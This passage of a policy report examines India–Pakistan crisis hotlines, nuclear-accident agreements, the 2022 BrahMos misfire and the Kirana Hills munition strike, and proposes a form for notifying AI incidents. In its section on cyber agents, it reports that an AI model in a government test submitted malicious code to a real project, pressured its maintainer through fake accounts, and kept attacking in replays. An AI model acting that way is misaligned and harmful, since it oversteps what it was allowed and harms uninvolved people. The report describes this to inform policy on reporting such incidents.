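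Chinese experts have still given good reasons for a channel. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned in May that one country could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, and suggested a communication mechanism for such incidents along with joint or parallel exercises. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported incident reporting, but said China would not accept a framework that the United States defined alone. Pakistan would very likely reject one that India defined alone.

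### A separate line or a new procedure

India and Pakistan could set up a line just for AI or add an AI procedure to the lines they have.

A separate line would connect people who understood the technology and could deal with incidents that have nothing to do with the army. If an AI agent run by an Indian company damaged a Pakistani bank's computers, the DGMOs would not be the obvious people to discuss it. A separate line would also be a backup if the DGMO line failed again.

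An officer who sees a drone cross the border usually can't tell whether AI was flying it. If AI incidents had their own hotline, he would have to decide what had caused the intrusion before he knew which line to use. A line for rare events would also sit idle most of the time, and the record of the lesser-used India–Pakistan lines suggests that officials would neglect it. The staff at either end would then not know each other when they had to use it.

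Adding a procedure therefore looks better, at least at first. The DGMOs would handle incidents involving armed forces or the border, and the foreign secretaries would handle the rest, with technical staff on call for both. Both lines would carry the same authenticated text form, and each would back up the other. An official unsure which line to use could use either, and the receiving office would pass the message on. A short test message in the weekly DGMO call would reveal most equipment faults.

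This arrangement could weaken the DGMO line, which works partly because it handles a narrow range of subjects and both armies control it. If diplomats and engineers began sending messages over it about software failures, an urgent warning about troops could get lost among them. The two sides should therefore start with incidents that might look like an attack and leave out ordinary technical faults.

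Whether anyone will answer a hotline matters more than what form it takes. North Korea has not answered South Korean calls on the inter-Korean lines for years, and India says Pakistan refused to talk on the first morning of the fighting in May 2025. A government that believes it has been attacked may want to retaliate before it listens to an explanation, and would be even less willing to wait for an explanation that nobody can yet give.

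## Notifying accidents with nuclear weapons and missiles

India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to tell each other immediately about certain accidents with nuclear weapons. Neither is known to have had such an accident. The closest case came on 9 March 2022, when an Indian air force unit accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. India admitted the launch two days later, though the 2007 agreement probably did not require it to do so.

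### What the 2007 agreement requires

*Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents* (Mishra and Ahmed, 2014), a joint study by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, identifies the main fear behind the agreement as one side mistaking the other's accidental nuclear explosion for a deliberate attack. The signed text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs as *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons*, has eight short articles.

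Article 1 requires each government to maintain and improve its own safeguards "as it deems necessary", so neither can demand a particular safety device from the other.

Article 2 requires each government to notify the other "immediately" of an accident relating to nuclear weapons under its jurisdiction or control, if the accident could cause fallout that harms both countries or could start a nuclear war between them. The text does not define "immediately" in minutes or hours. The notifying government must also act at once to minimise the radiological consequences.

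A later sentence in Article 2 narrows the duty to accidents that may cause an "international transboundary release" of radiological significance "or have security implication for the other Party". Grammatically, "security implication" could describe either the release (the narrow reading) or the accident itself (the wide reading). Suppose a lorry carrying a Pakistani warhead catches fire 300 km from the border and scatters plutonium over a few fields. No radiation reaches India, so on the narrow reading Pakistan need not notify India. But Indian satellites might show troops rushing to close roads around a nuclear convoy, and India might conclude that Pakistan was dispersing its weapons for war. The wide reading would require Pakistan to notify India. That reading is better, because the words about nuclear war would otherwise add almost nothing, but a government that wanted to stay silent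 could make a respectable argument for the narrow one.

The phrase about transboundary release comes almost word for word from a 1986 convention on nuclear accidents. The convention was drafted after the Chernobyl disaster, and India and Pakistan have both joined it. The Stimson Center memo describes the 2007 agreement's omission of accidents in civilian nuclear programmes as regrettable, but the convention already covers the civilian accidents most likely to affect a neighbour.

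Under Article 3, a government that has had such an accident must act in a way that makes misinterpretation less likely. If the accident is likely to affect the other country, the government must also send that country "relevant information" without delay. Article 4 names the foreign secretaries' and DGMO hotlines as channels and allows others, including diplomatic ones. Either side may also use these channels to request urgent information, but the other is not required to answer.

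Article 5 bars a government from passing what it learns to a third party without consent, unless the information concerns the environment, public health or safety. That exception would cover most of what people would want to know about a radioactive leak. It would matter less for an accident without radiation, such as a misfired missile, where confidentiality might make it easier for a government to notify the other early.

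### Whether it is still in force

The agreement lasts five years at a time, and both governments have to agree to each extension, whereas the 2005 missile agreement renews automatically.

India and Pakistan extended the agreement from 21 February 2012, after officials at expert-level talks recommended it, according to Dawn. No such talks took place in 2017. Pakistan proposed an extension and India accepted by diplomatic note, Dawn reported at the time. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) gives the new term as 2017–2022. The High Commission of India in Islamabad said the previous term ended on 20 February 2017, so the new one ran out on 20 February 2022, 17 days before the BrahMos accident.

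Neither government appears to have announced a renewal in 2022. They could have exchanged notes privately, but they had publicised both earlier extensions, so the silence is some evidence that the agreement lapsed. However, the Stimson Center memo treated it as current in May 2024. In April 2025, Pakistan said it might suspend all its bilateral agreements with India, and South Asian Voices (2025), a Stimson Center publication, warned that month that the status of the nuclear CBMs was ambiguous. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the 2007 agreement is still in force. If the two governments did renew it in 2022, the current term ends on 20 February 2027.

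### The flight of 9 March 2022

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar*, a reconstruction from official statements and open sources, Pakistan's air force first detected the missile at 18:43:43 Pakistani time, near Sirsa, 104 km inside India. The missile flew south-west for 70–80 km, then turned north-west and crossed the border at 18:46:45. It crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu at 18:50:29, damaging a wall in a residential area but hurting nobody.

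Pakistani officers therefore had about three minutes between detecting the missile and seeing it enter their airspace. They may have missed the start of the flight. Indian officials said the missile was launched near Ambala, almost 175 km from Sirsa, and the Federation of American Scientists considers this more likely because Ambala has a known BrahMos base. At the speeds Pakistan reported, the missile would have taken three or four minutes to cover that distance.

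Pakistan's figures for the missile's speed also don't quite match. Dawn (2022) reported that an air force spokesman told a military briefing the missile flew at 40,000 feet and Mach 2.5 to 3. He also said it covered 124 km inside Pakistan in three minutes and 44 seconds, which is an average of about 2,000 km/h, or Mach 1.9 at that height. The missile may have slowed as it came down, or the tracking may have been less accurate than the briefing implied. Indian defence sources disputed Pakistan's map of the route and its guess that the missile had been heading for a firing range in Rajasthan.

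Pakistan didn't try to shoot the missile down. Officials explained that their peacetime procedures differ from their wartime ones. The air force reportedly stopped military and civilian flights for nearly six hours and kept forward bases on high alert until 14 March. USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, noted later reports suggesting that Pakistan had also prepared a retaliatory strike but held back.

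The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, was probably exaggerating when it wrote that the two countries came extremely close to full-scale war. Pakistan soon established that the missile was unarmed, and its public response was mostly ridicule. The nuclear policy scholar Frank O'Donnell told South Asian Voices that Pakistan had other reasons to suspect an accident, because it saw no matching Indian troop movements and intercepted no unusual communications. It would have detected both during the standoff of February 2019.

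Several writers called this the first time one nuclear power had accidentally fired a missile into another. The Federation of American Scientists later added a correction noting that a Soviet missile had gone far off course and landed in China in September 1986.

### What each government told the other

India did not use the military hotline that evening, according to Pakistani officials. Neither country used the foreign secretaries' line either, which the Stimson Center memo describes as a missed chance to show that the launch was unintended. Pakistan is not known to have called India to ask about the launch. Its military made the incident public at the briefing on 10 March.

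India's defence ministry acknowledged the launch the next day. It blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance and called the incident "deeply regrettable" (DW, *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*, 2022). On 12 March Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires and demanded a joint investigation (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*, 2022). Pakistan also published a list of questions, which asked why India had not informed it immediately, whether Indian missiles were kept ready to fire during maintenance, and whether "some rogue elements" had launched this one (Pakistan Press Information Department, *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile*, 2022). The list did not cite the 2007 agreement or any other agreement.

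India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament on 15 March that the missile had launched at around 7 pm during maintenance and inspection. He said "it was later learnt" that it had landed in Pakistan (Rediff, 2022), but did not specify how much later.

India's own inquiry examined 16 witnesses. On 23 August the air force announced that the government had dismissed three officers who had departed from standard procedures, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). ThePrint (2022) reported that one of them was the commanding officer of the BrahMos unit.

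More details became public because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In March 2024 the air force told the court that the missile's combat connectors had been left plugged into a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. The crew should have disconnected them before a road convoy moved the launcher. The connectors are unlikely to fully explain the launch, because early reports indicated that someone would also have had to get past safety locks and enter launch codes.

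### Whether India had a duty to tell Pakistan

| Agreement | Did it apply? |
| --- | --- |
| 2007, nuclear-weapons accidents | Almost certainly not. The missile was conventional, and the agreement may have expired |
| 2005, ballistic missile tests | No. This was a cruise missile, and nobody had planned a test |
| 1999 Lahore memorandum | Arguably, since its promise extends to any "unexplained" incident that could start a nuclear war |
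| 1991, airspace violations (Article 1) | Arguably, but the duty is to report the results of an investigation |
| 1991, flight safety (Article 5) | Probably, though the wording is soft |

American air force intelligence lists the BrahMos as a conventional missile, and the Federation of American Scientists found no public evidence that it can carry a nuclear warhead. But an unnamed Pakistani official described it to Reuters as nuclear-capable, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. If the official were right, Pakistan could argue that any BrahMos accident relates to nuclear weapons.

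The best-known criticism of India is based on the 1991 airspace agreement. In *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, published in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Christopher Clary argued that India's two-day delay in reporting the launch appeared to contradict Article 1, which requires accidental violations to be investigated and the results reported "without delay".

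India could argue that Article 1 may not have been meant to cover missiles, because the rest of the *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* is about military aircraft. It could also point out that Article 1 doesn't require a warning before the investigation is over. On that reading, the two days of silence were not a breach, although an inquiry that took more than five months was hardly prompt.

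Article 5 is a stronger basis for a duty to notify, though Clary did not rely on it. Under it, each country "should promptly" tell the other about matters of flight safety over the army telephone line. The supersonic missile crossed busy air routes, several airliners were close to its path, and India had issued no warning to pilots. That is a matter of flight safety whether or not a missile counts as an aircraft. India could still reply that "should" is weaker than "shall", and that Article 5 sets no deadline.

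### Why a state keeps quiet

India has never fully explained its silence, but its later statements and actions suggest several reasons.

Embarrassment was one reason. According to The Wire, a government lawyer told the Delhi High Court in March 2023 that "we stood embarrassed before the international community" and that the accident could have led to war, though the government was defending the dismissals and so had reason to stress how serious the mistake was. India also had money at stake, having agreed six weeks before the accident to sell BrahMos missiles to the Philippines for about $375 million, its largest defence export contract. The Federation of American Scientists points out that human error was a more convenient explanation than a faulty missile.

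Clary raises the possibility that officials also did not know where the missile had gone, and the phrase "later learnt" is consistent with this. Officials are reluctant to give a rival an account that may turn out to be wrong, and India's account of the cause did change within days. But if they wait until they are certain, the other side may already have made its most dangerous decisions by the time they call.

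A call could also have exposed a weakness. The wreckage of an advanced missile is useful to an enemy, and Clary suggests that India may have hoped Pakistan would not notice the missile or find the debris. According to the Atlantic Council, India shut down missile systems after the accident to prevent further launches. An officer who explained this sensible precaution on the hotline would have told Pakistan that some of India's missiles were temporarily out of use.

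Fear of retaliation can discourage a government from reporting an accidental launch, or encourage it to report one. A government that admits a missile is its own removes any doubt about whom to retaliate against. Pakistan had little doubt in this case, because it had watched the missile arrive from India. It needed to know whether the launch was deliberate and whether more missiles were coming, and a call would have helped with both.

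A rough calculation shows when a government does better to hide an accident. Let A be the harm it suffers from admitting the accident, C the harm from being caught hiding it, and d the chance that the rival finds out. Silence is the better choice when d × C is less than A. If C is twice A, the government does better to stay quiet whenever it thinks the chance of discovery is below one half. But d is close to 1 for a missile that crosses a rival's radar screens and lands beside a town, so India's silence made sense only if it did not know where the missile was or expected to suffer little more for hiding the accident than for admitting it. The second expectation would have been about right, since Pakistan protested and took the matter to the United Nations, but India still ran its own inquiry on its own terms. C could be higher in a crisis, when it could include a missile strike.

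The same problem exists within a military, where a crew that expects dismissal for an accident has a reason to check everything twice before telling headquarters. There is no evidence that the BrahMos crew delayed its report, but the next crew will know that three officers were dismissed.

### Wording that might change the decision

A treaty can do little about the chance of discovery, but it can make owning up cheaper and silence more expensive. The clause below is an illustration that no government has signed or proposed:

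"If a party learns that a missile or uncrewed aircraft under its control has or may have entered the other party's airspace without permission, it shall notify the other party within 30 minutes, even if it does not know the cause. The notice is confidential and is not an admission of fault."

A border crossing would trigger the duty to notify, so officers would not have to decide whether the weapon counted as nuclear. The words "may have entered" cover cases where the weapon's route is uncertain. Ambala is roughly 200 km from Pakistan and the BrahMos can fly at least that far, so the duty would have begun almost as soon as the missile was launched. Separating the first notice from the explanation would remove the main loophole in the 1991 agreement.

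A call after thirty minutes would have come too late to warn Pakistan before the crash, but early in the six hours when Pakistan kept its aircraft on the ground and considered what to do.

Requiring the country that detects the missile to notify the other would also help. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects and this could create a risk of nuclear war. Under a similar rule, Pakistan would have called India within minutes. If the rule had also required a reply, India could not have waited to see whether anyone had noticed the missile.

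Even a confidential notice might leak, and a general who expects a leak will hesitate to report an accident. An attacker could also abuse the clause by firing one missile to test the other side's air defences and then reporting an accident. The receiving side would have to check the notice against whatever else it could see, as Pakistan apparently did in 2022.

Clary and the Stimson Center memo both recommend advance notice of cruise missile tests. The memo argues that this would have left Pakistan better prepared for the accident, but India had no test planned and so would have had nothing to announce. Clary concedes that notice would probably not have averted the launch. He more usefully suggests that both countries aim their missiles by default at empty land, such as the Thar desert. This would limit the damage from an accidental launch, though it would not make either country more honest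 about one.

India may see no need for any of this. A separate Stimson Center commentary argues that Indian officials can treat the misfire as an isolated incident and so have little incentive to negotiate over cruise missiles. But a duty to make one telephone call would be a smaller commitment than the joint investigation Pakistan demanded. The two governments could add it to the 1991 airspace agreement, which already specifies the telephone line. India evidently still finds the 1991 texts useful, since it invoked the companion agreement on military exercises after the warship collision of September 2026 (Hindustan Times, *India protests Pakistan warship collision*, 2026).

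## Notifying AI incidents

In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's top military officer during the fighting of May 2025, said that an Indian loitering munition had probably hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by accident. If Chauhan is right, an uncrewed weapon came down near a suspected warhead store during the fighting. Nobody has reported that India told Pakistan about it. No source shows that AI was the cause, but the accident is the closest India and Pakistan have come to the kind of AI incident that rivals might want to warn each other about.

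### The strike on Kirana Hills

Chauhan was speaking at the Vivekananda Centre in New Delhi on 25 August, according to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026). He said that before striking Sargodha, a major Pakistani air base, India had sent "a lot of loitering munitions" to look for radars in the area. They could circle for about two hours, and Deccan Chronicle quoted him as saying that one that found no target "comes down and hits somewhere". He said one of them "must have come and hit one of those hills".

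Chauhan's "must have" suggests he was inferring this. He offered it as a possible reason for the smoke in pictures that Pakistani media had shown. The press reports mention no flight record or wreckage. He also placed the hills about 10 km north of Sargodha, but the Indian fact-checking site Alt News places them about 8 km south-east of the air base, which matches the map.

India had earlier denied hitting the hills. A journalist asked about them on 12 May 2025, two days after the ceasefire. ThePrint's *Did India hit ‘nuke storage’ facility in Pakistan’s Kirana Hills?* reported that Air Marshal A. K. Bharti, who ran India's air operations, thanked him for the news that they housed "some nuclear installation" and added, "We have not hit Kirana Hills, whatever is there." According to The Week (2026), Chauhan said that Bharti had "rightly clarified that we did not target Kirana Hills". But Bharti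 had denied hitting the hills, not just targeting them. He may have meant that India had not aimed at them, or he may not yet have known about a stray munition.

Pakistan rejected Chauhan's claims as "self-contradictory and retrospective", according to a briefing transcript from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). The spokesperson said that "no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure was compromised" but did not say whether anything had landed on an empty slope. Pakistan has reasons not to confirm a hit, because it would have to admit that a drone had got past its air defences and would draw more attention to whatever it keeps in the hills.

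The best independent evidence comes from Damien Symon, an analyst of satellite images. Business Today's *India struck Pakistan's nuclear warheads depot Kirana Hills during Op Sindoor* (2025) reports that Symon found an impact on one side of a hill with nothing of value close by, and no damage to the tunnels further away. He concluded that it "must've been a warning strike". Chauhan and Symon roughly agree on where the weapon landed but disagree on why.

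A retired Indian major general, Dhruv Katoch, took Chauhan's remarks as proof that India had not meant to hit the hills, but also said the weapon had struck them "very, very accurately", according to IANS's *Experts react to ex-CDS Chauhan's remarks on Kirana Hills incident* (2026). A hit on the hills is weak evidence of careful aim if many munitions were in the air. India has not published the real figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the hills make up 5 per cent of the area where a munition might come down, and 20 munitions run out of fuel at random points. The chance that at least one lands in the hills is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With three munitions, it is about 14 per cent.

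It is also unclear when the munition came down. The timing matters because Katoch thinks the incident made the United States take the war seriously. Vice President Vance telephoned Prime Minister Modi on the night of 9 May, so Katoch can only be right if the munition fell before then. Another expert IANS interviewed, the former diplomat K. P. Fabian, thought the Indian officers were hinting that Pakistan took the drone for an attack on its warheads and therefore asked for a ceasefire. The officers have produced no evidence for this. Rediff's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency said on 15 May 2025 that it had no information of a radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

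### How a Harop finds its target

NDTV's *Low On Fuel, Indian Drone Inadvertently Hit Pak's Kirana Hills Nuke Facility* (2026) described the weapon as "likely" a Harop, which Israel Aerospace Industries designed. The New Indian Express attributed that identification to Chauhan, but its quotes from him mention only "loitering munitions".

A crew launches the Harop from a canister on a truck or ship and sends it to a search area. According to Airforce Technology, a trade website, it can then find a target in two ways. If an enemy radar is transmitting, the Harop can home in on the signal automatically. If the target gives off no signal, perhaps because the enemy has switched the radar off, a human operator looks for it through the Harop's camera and directs the attack. The operator can call off an attack, and the Harop then goes back to circling.

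IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) describes only one sensor, the camera. It advertises "human-in-the-loop" control and an endurance of nine hours. Before launch, people can therefore choose where the weapon will search. While it circles, they can accept or refuse a target, and they can abort an attack after it has begun. IAI does not explain what the Harop does when its fuel runs low, or whether an operator can steer it towards empty ground. The operator also needs a working radio link to intervene after launch. IAI advertises immunity to satellite-navigation jamming, but that would not protect the link.

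IAI's Harpy allows much less human control than the Harop. It targets only radars, and IAI's *HARPY* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". Brookings cites Paul Scharre's definition of loitering munitions as weapons that search for, choose and attack targets with no way for a human to intervene. That fits the Harpy but not a Harop with an operator at the controls. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, by the academics Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode, nonetheless lists both as anti-radiation systems, which home in on radars.

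Chauhan describes a munition that hunts for radars, which could be either of these weapons. The two-hour limit is hard to reconcile with the nine hours that IAI advertises for the Harop, unless the munition had already flown a long way or its crew had set a shorter limit. Nothing in his account implies that the software made a mistake. The weapon looked for a radar, did not find one and came down, as he says such weapons do. Homing in on a radar signal also does not require AI in the modern sense.

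### What should trigger a notice

An agreement to report AI incidents needs a trigger that an officer can apply before anyone knows what caused the incident. If India and Pakistan had agreed in 2025 to report AI malfunctions, Indian officers could reasonably have decided that Kirana Hills did not qualify.

The idea of sharing information about AI incidents as a confidence-building measure dates back at least to a 2023 workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. In the proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) listed incident sharing among six measures for foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They separated accidents from inadvertent escalation, much as McClafferty does, and added unintentional conflict, in which uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave keeps states from signalling clearly to each other. These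 categories are useful for studying an incident afterwards, but a duty officer with a missing drone would not know which one applied.

Most current rules on AI incidents define them by the harm done. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm, such as an injury or damage to infrastructure. It uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

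A munition that used AI but landed harmlessly on a bare hillside would not meet these definitions of an incident. Rivals need to worry more about the other side's response than about the damage the weapon does. The OECD's definition of a hazard comes closer to covering such a case, but officials would have to read it as including harm from a mistaken retaliation.

The deadlines are also too long for a crisis like the one between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when the fighting lasted four days. The AI Act generally gives companies up to 15 days to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, and two days if critical infrastructure is affected. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models also sets 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CERT-In, India's cyber security agency, requires companies and government bodies to report many kinds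 of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. On 10 May, India and Pakistan went from a request for a call to a ceasefire in less than six hours.

The following trigger is an illustration that no government has signed or proposed:

"A party shall notify the other within 30 minutes of learning that an uncrewed or automated system under its jurisdiction has, or may have, struck or entered an unintended place or network, if the other party could take this for an attack on its nuclear forces, military command or essential services. It shall also give notice of any forged order or statement in the name of its leaders or commanders that could have the same effect."

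The word "automated" means officers don't have to argue about whether a system counts as AI. The phrase "did not intend" makes the duty workable in wartime, because a rule based on crossing the border would have required India to report every munition it sent to Sargodha, which no army would do. The phrase "under its jurisdiction" means the duty also covers private companies.

The weakest part of the notification test is the phrase "could take this for an attack", because the sender has to guess what its rival will think. But any narrower test would leave out cases that matter. A list of protected places, for example, would be easier to apply, but India and Pakistan have probably left their warhead stores off the lists they exchange every January.

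### Weapons, cyber agents and forged orders

The trigger covers three quite different kinds of event.

| Event | Who would probably know first | How soon | Evidence that nobody ordered it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An autonomous weapon strays | The owner, if the radio link works; otherwise the country it lands in | Seconds to hours | Flight logs held by the owner; wreckage held by the rival |
| A cyber agent enters the rival's systems | The operator, if anyone is watching; otherwise perhaps nobody | Minutes to months | Activity logs, or a repeat of the run that went wrong |
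| A forged order appears | The office whose name the forger used | Minutes after it reaches that office | Very little beyond a denial |

**Autonomous weapons.** India might have known that it had lost a munition near Sargodha without knowing where it fell. Pakistan could see the smoke but had no access to the mission plan. An empty fuel tank in the wreckage would be consistent with Chauhan's account, but equally consistent with a commander deliberately sending the weapon into the hills at the end of its flight.

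The mission plan would be better evidence if India could show it hadn't written the plan afterwards. One way is to send Pakistan a hash of each plan before launch, with random characters added to the file beforehand so that nobody can guess its contents from the hash. After an accident, India could hand over the file for that mission, and Pakistan could check that it matched the hash. But India could cheat by sending hashes of two different plans for the same mission and later revealing whichever suited its story, and Pakistan could estimate the number of upcoming missions from the number of hashes. The plan also wouldn't show what an operator did after the weapon was launched. An army might accept this arrangement for exercises near the border, but probably not during a war.

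**Cyber agents.** An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps, often without a person approving each one. Several have gone outside their test environments in 2026, including the OpenAI agent that Gryazin mentions. The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a cyber security test in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute described the incident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and reported that no harm had resulted. Anthropic's assessment that month noted that the model had internet access and was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

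The tester was part of a government. If an Indian government laboratory had run the same test and the project had belonged to a Pakistani ministry, Pakistan would have correctly traced the attack on its systems to the Indian state, but it would have been unsure whether India intended the attack.

The institute could replay the scenario, which an army investigating a crashed drone cannot do. If a model attacks again without orders, that is some evidence that nobody ordered the first attack. But in the replays, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Pakistan could accept that nobody had ordered an attack like this and still hold India responsible for running such a model with its safeguards off. Pakistan would also have to take India's word that the replay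 used the same model and instructions, unless India let Pakistani engineers run it.

The sender would often be tempted to keep quiet because, unlike the BrahMos missile, an intrusion can go unnoticed for months, and its victim may never learn who was behind it. The temptation would be stronger if the intrusion began as espionage. Suppose an Indian AI agent sent to copy diplomatic files strays into a military command network. To report it, India would have to reveal that it was spying and give up whatever access it had. It would probably do so only if it feared that Pakistan was about to mistake the intrusion for the start of a war. The admission would be slightly easier if the notice described how to recognise and stop the agent without explaining what it was for.

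**Forged orders.** An office can usually identify a forgery of its orders at once, because it knows what orders it has given, but anyone else has to look for mistakes. On 13 May 2025 people on social media shared a memo in which Pakistan's government appeared to confirm a radiation leak, and some posts traced the leak to Kirana Hills. Alt News found that the memo misspelled "confidential" and "northern", gave the time of the leak as "24-55 hours", and named a safety division of which Alt News could find no public record. Malashenko (2025), in *Fact Check*, also judged the memo a likely forgery, and noted that the atomic energy agency had announced no leak, although the memo claimed that the agency had been informed.

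Neither fact-check showed that AI had produced the memo. It misspells "confidential", which suggests a careless person wrote it, because today's language models rarely make that mistake. Someone using one could produce a better forgery with little skill. The memo also appeared after the ceasefire, and two days passed before the atomic energy agency's statement. If a fake order to move nuclear missiles had been released on the night of 9 May, before the ceasefire, it would have had to be exposed much faster.

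Pakistan could not prove that an order was forged, since a government that had given such an order might also deny it. An authenticated message would at least show that the denial came from Pakistan, and India could look for signs that launchers were not moving. Unlike a stray drone, a forgery need not embarrass the country that reports it, because the forger may be a stranger and the government has done nothing wrong. India and Pakistan would therefore probably find notices about forged orders the easiest of the three to accept.

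### A message form, tried on Kirana Hills

The form below is an illustration that no government has signed or proposed. It is filled in as if India had lost track of a munition on the morning of 10 May 2025 and decided to tell Pakistan. The times and the number of other munitions are invented.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Message and priority | No. 1, urgent, 11:20 Indian time |
| Type | Weapon, network intrusion or forged order: weapon |
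| What may have happened | An uncrewed weapon may have come down somewhere we did not intend |
| Place and time | Within 15 km of Sargodha, between 10:30 and 11:15 |
| Is it still active? | No |
| Could it happen again? | Yes, with up to four others, until 13:00 |
| What we have done | Told their operators to keep them away from the hills |
| Cause | Not yet known |
| What we ask | Tell us if you have found it |
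| Next message | By 12:20, even if we know nothing more |

The form has no field for what the weapon might have hit. If India had written "your warhead store", it would have revealed what it knew about the hills, and Pakistan would have had to confirm or deny that the store was there. Bharti avoided the same problem with a joke. A circle of 15 km around Sargodha includes the hills without singling them out, but the entry about operators then does single them out. India would do better to write "away from areas outside the air base" in that entry.

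If the sender promises to write again in an hour, the receiving officers are less likely to take its silence until then as a sign of bad faith. A fixed time also means the sender can't put off the second message until an inquiry has finished.

The message would have reached Pakistan at a bad moment. According to The Week (2026), Chauhan said that when Pakistan asked to talk, at about 10 a.m., India's air chief asked whether he should still strike Sargodha, and Chauhan told him to go ahead. He also described a principle that India, not Pakistan, should deliver the last strike. Pakistani officers might therefore have received an assurance about one drone while India was attacking, or about to attack, an air base a few kilometres away.

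That could have been useful, even though it would have looked absurd. A government under attack has to judge how far the attacker means to go, and an attack on conventional air power is much less alarming than the start of an attempt to destroy nuclear weapons. Pakistan would not have needed to believe India fully, because its officers could have compared the message with what they saw: a single small impact on a bare slope, with the tunnels undamaged and no larger weapons following.

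India would have had reasons not to send the form. The entry about four other munitions would have helped Pakistani gunners, so a commander would probably have left it blank. A confidential admission on 10 May would also have made Bharti's public denial on 12 May harder, since Pakistan could have leaked the message. If India learned about the hit only from Pakistani television, it could not have sent anything in time.

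Pakistan should therefore be able to use the same form to ask a question. It could have reported that something had come down near Sargodha at a certain time and asked whether more were on the way. This would have revealed little, because India already knew that it was attacking Sargodha. Pakistan would have had to be as vague about the place as India, or India would have learned from the question which hill Pakistan was worried about.

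### How the form could fail

A government could send a false notice to weaken its rival's defences. India, for example, might warn that a faulty program had got into Pakistan's air defence network, hoping that Pakistani engineers would shut the network down to look for it. The parties should agree that no notice may include a request to switch off a defence or lower its readiness, and that the receiver may ignore any notice that does. Pranksters or third countries could also send false notices, but authentication would block most of these.

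An attack disguised as an accident is harder to deal with. Suppose Pakistan considers an intrusion equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If India reports nine accidents in ten, and falsely reports three attacks in ten as accidents, a report raises the chance of an accident from 50 to 75 per cent (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3)). If India falsely reported nine attacks in ten as accidents, the chance would stay at 50 per cent and the report would be useless as evidence.

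A notice that arrives before the victim has detected anything deserves much more trust than one that arrives an hour after the explosion, because an attacker who sent an early notice would lose the advantage of surprise. Both sides should therefore record when they received each notice and when they first saw the event. They should also count the incidents. A country whose drones stray near the same base four times in a month may be telling the truth each time, but its rival would be foolish to assume so. The sender must remain liable for any damage, or countries could use notices as cover for probing each other's defences.

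Private companies will often hold the facts about an AI incident. Shoker and colleagues noted in 2023 that most developers of foundation models are not governments, and suggested that AI companies could carry out some confidence-building measures themselves. They also argued that companies can share safety research without revealing what makes their models perform well. Information about incidents is harder to share safely, because the log of an agent that broke into a network also records how it did so. Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, wants developers to provide access for testing and systems that others can monitor and halt. This would help a government find out quickly what a model had done, if the developer was under its jurisdiction.

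An Indian bank might rent an AI agent from an American company and run it on servers in Singapore. If the agent then damaged a Pakistani power company's computers, the Indian government could learn about it from Pakistan. India's six-hour rule gives it a legal basis for demanding information from the bank, but the American company's lawyers would want to review any statement before its release. A duty to notify Pakistan would therefore need a matching domestic duty for companies to notify the Indian government, with a deadline in minutes for the first alert and protection for companies that raise false alarms in good faith. Even then, the first message to Pakistan would often contain little more than the name of the affected network and a promise to find out more. The July test was an easier case because the institute and Anthropic were both willing to investigate and publish what they found.

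The form could also fail if officials used it too often. In 2024 Indian border guards recovered nearly 300 drones in Punjab alone, most of them small ones flown by smugglers, and automated programs constantly probe government networks. If every drone and probe led to a notice, the officers receiving the notices would soon stop reading them carefully, and a government could hide a serious incident among the trivial ones. The trigger should exclude most of these incidents, since a smuggler's drone is unlikely to be mistaken for an attack on nuclear forces.

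A high threshold also has a drawback, because a government can describe almost any incident as minor to avoid reporting it. Each air force could make this less likely by using its map of the places its pilots are told not to hit. If a weapon landed within, say, 10 km of one of them, the duty officer would send the form without having to judge how the other country might react. Neither side would have to show the other its map. The rule would have covered Kirana Hills if Indian planners had marked the area as off limits, which they may well have done despite what Bharti told the press.

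## Why such agreements last or collapse in other rivalries

An incident form is useful only if officers still send it when relations are at their worst. India and Pakistan have kept exchanging lists of their nuclear sites even at such times, and did so on time in January 2026. The two Koreas signed broader military agreements, as did India and China, but these broke down at least partly in crises. Israel and Iran have never had such an agreement. Argentina and Brazil went furthest by opening their most sensitive nuclear plants to each other's inspectors.

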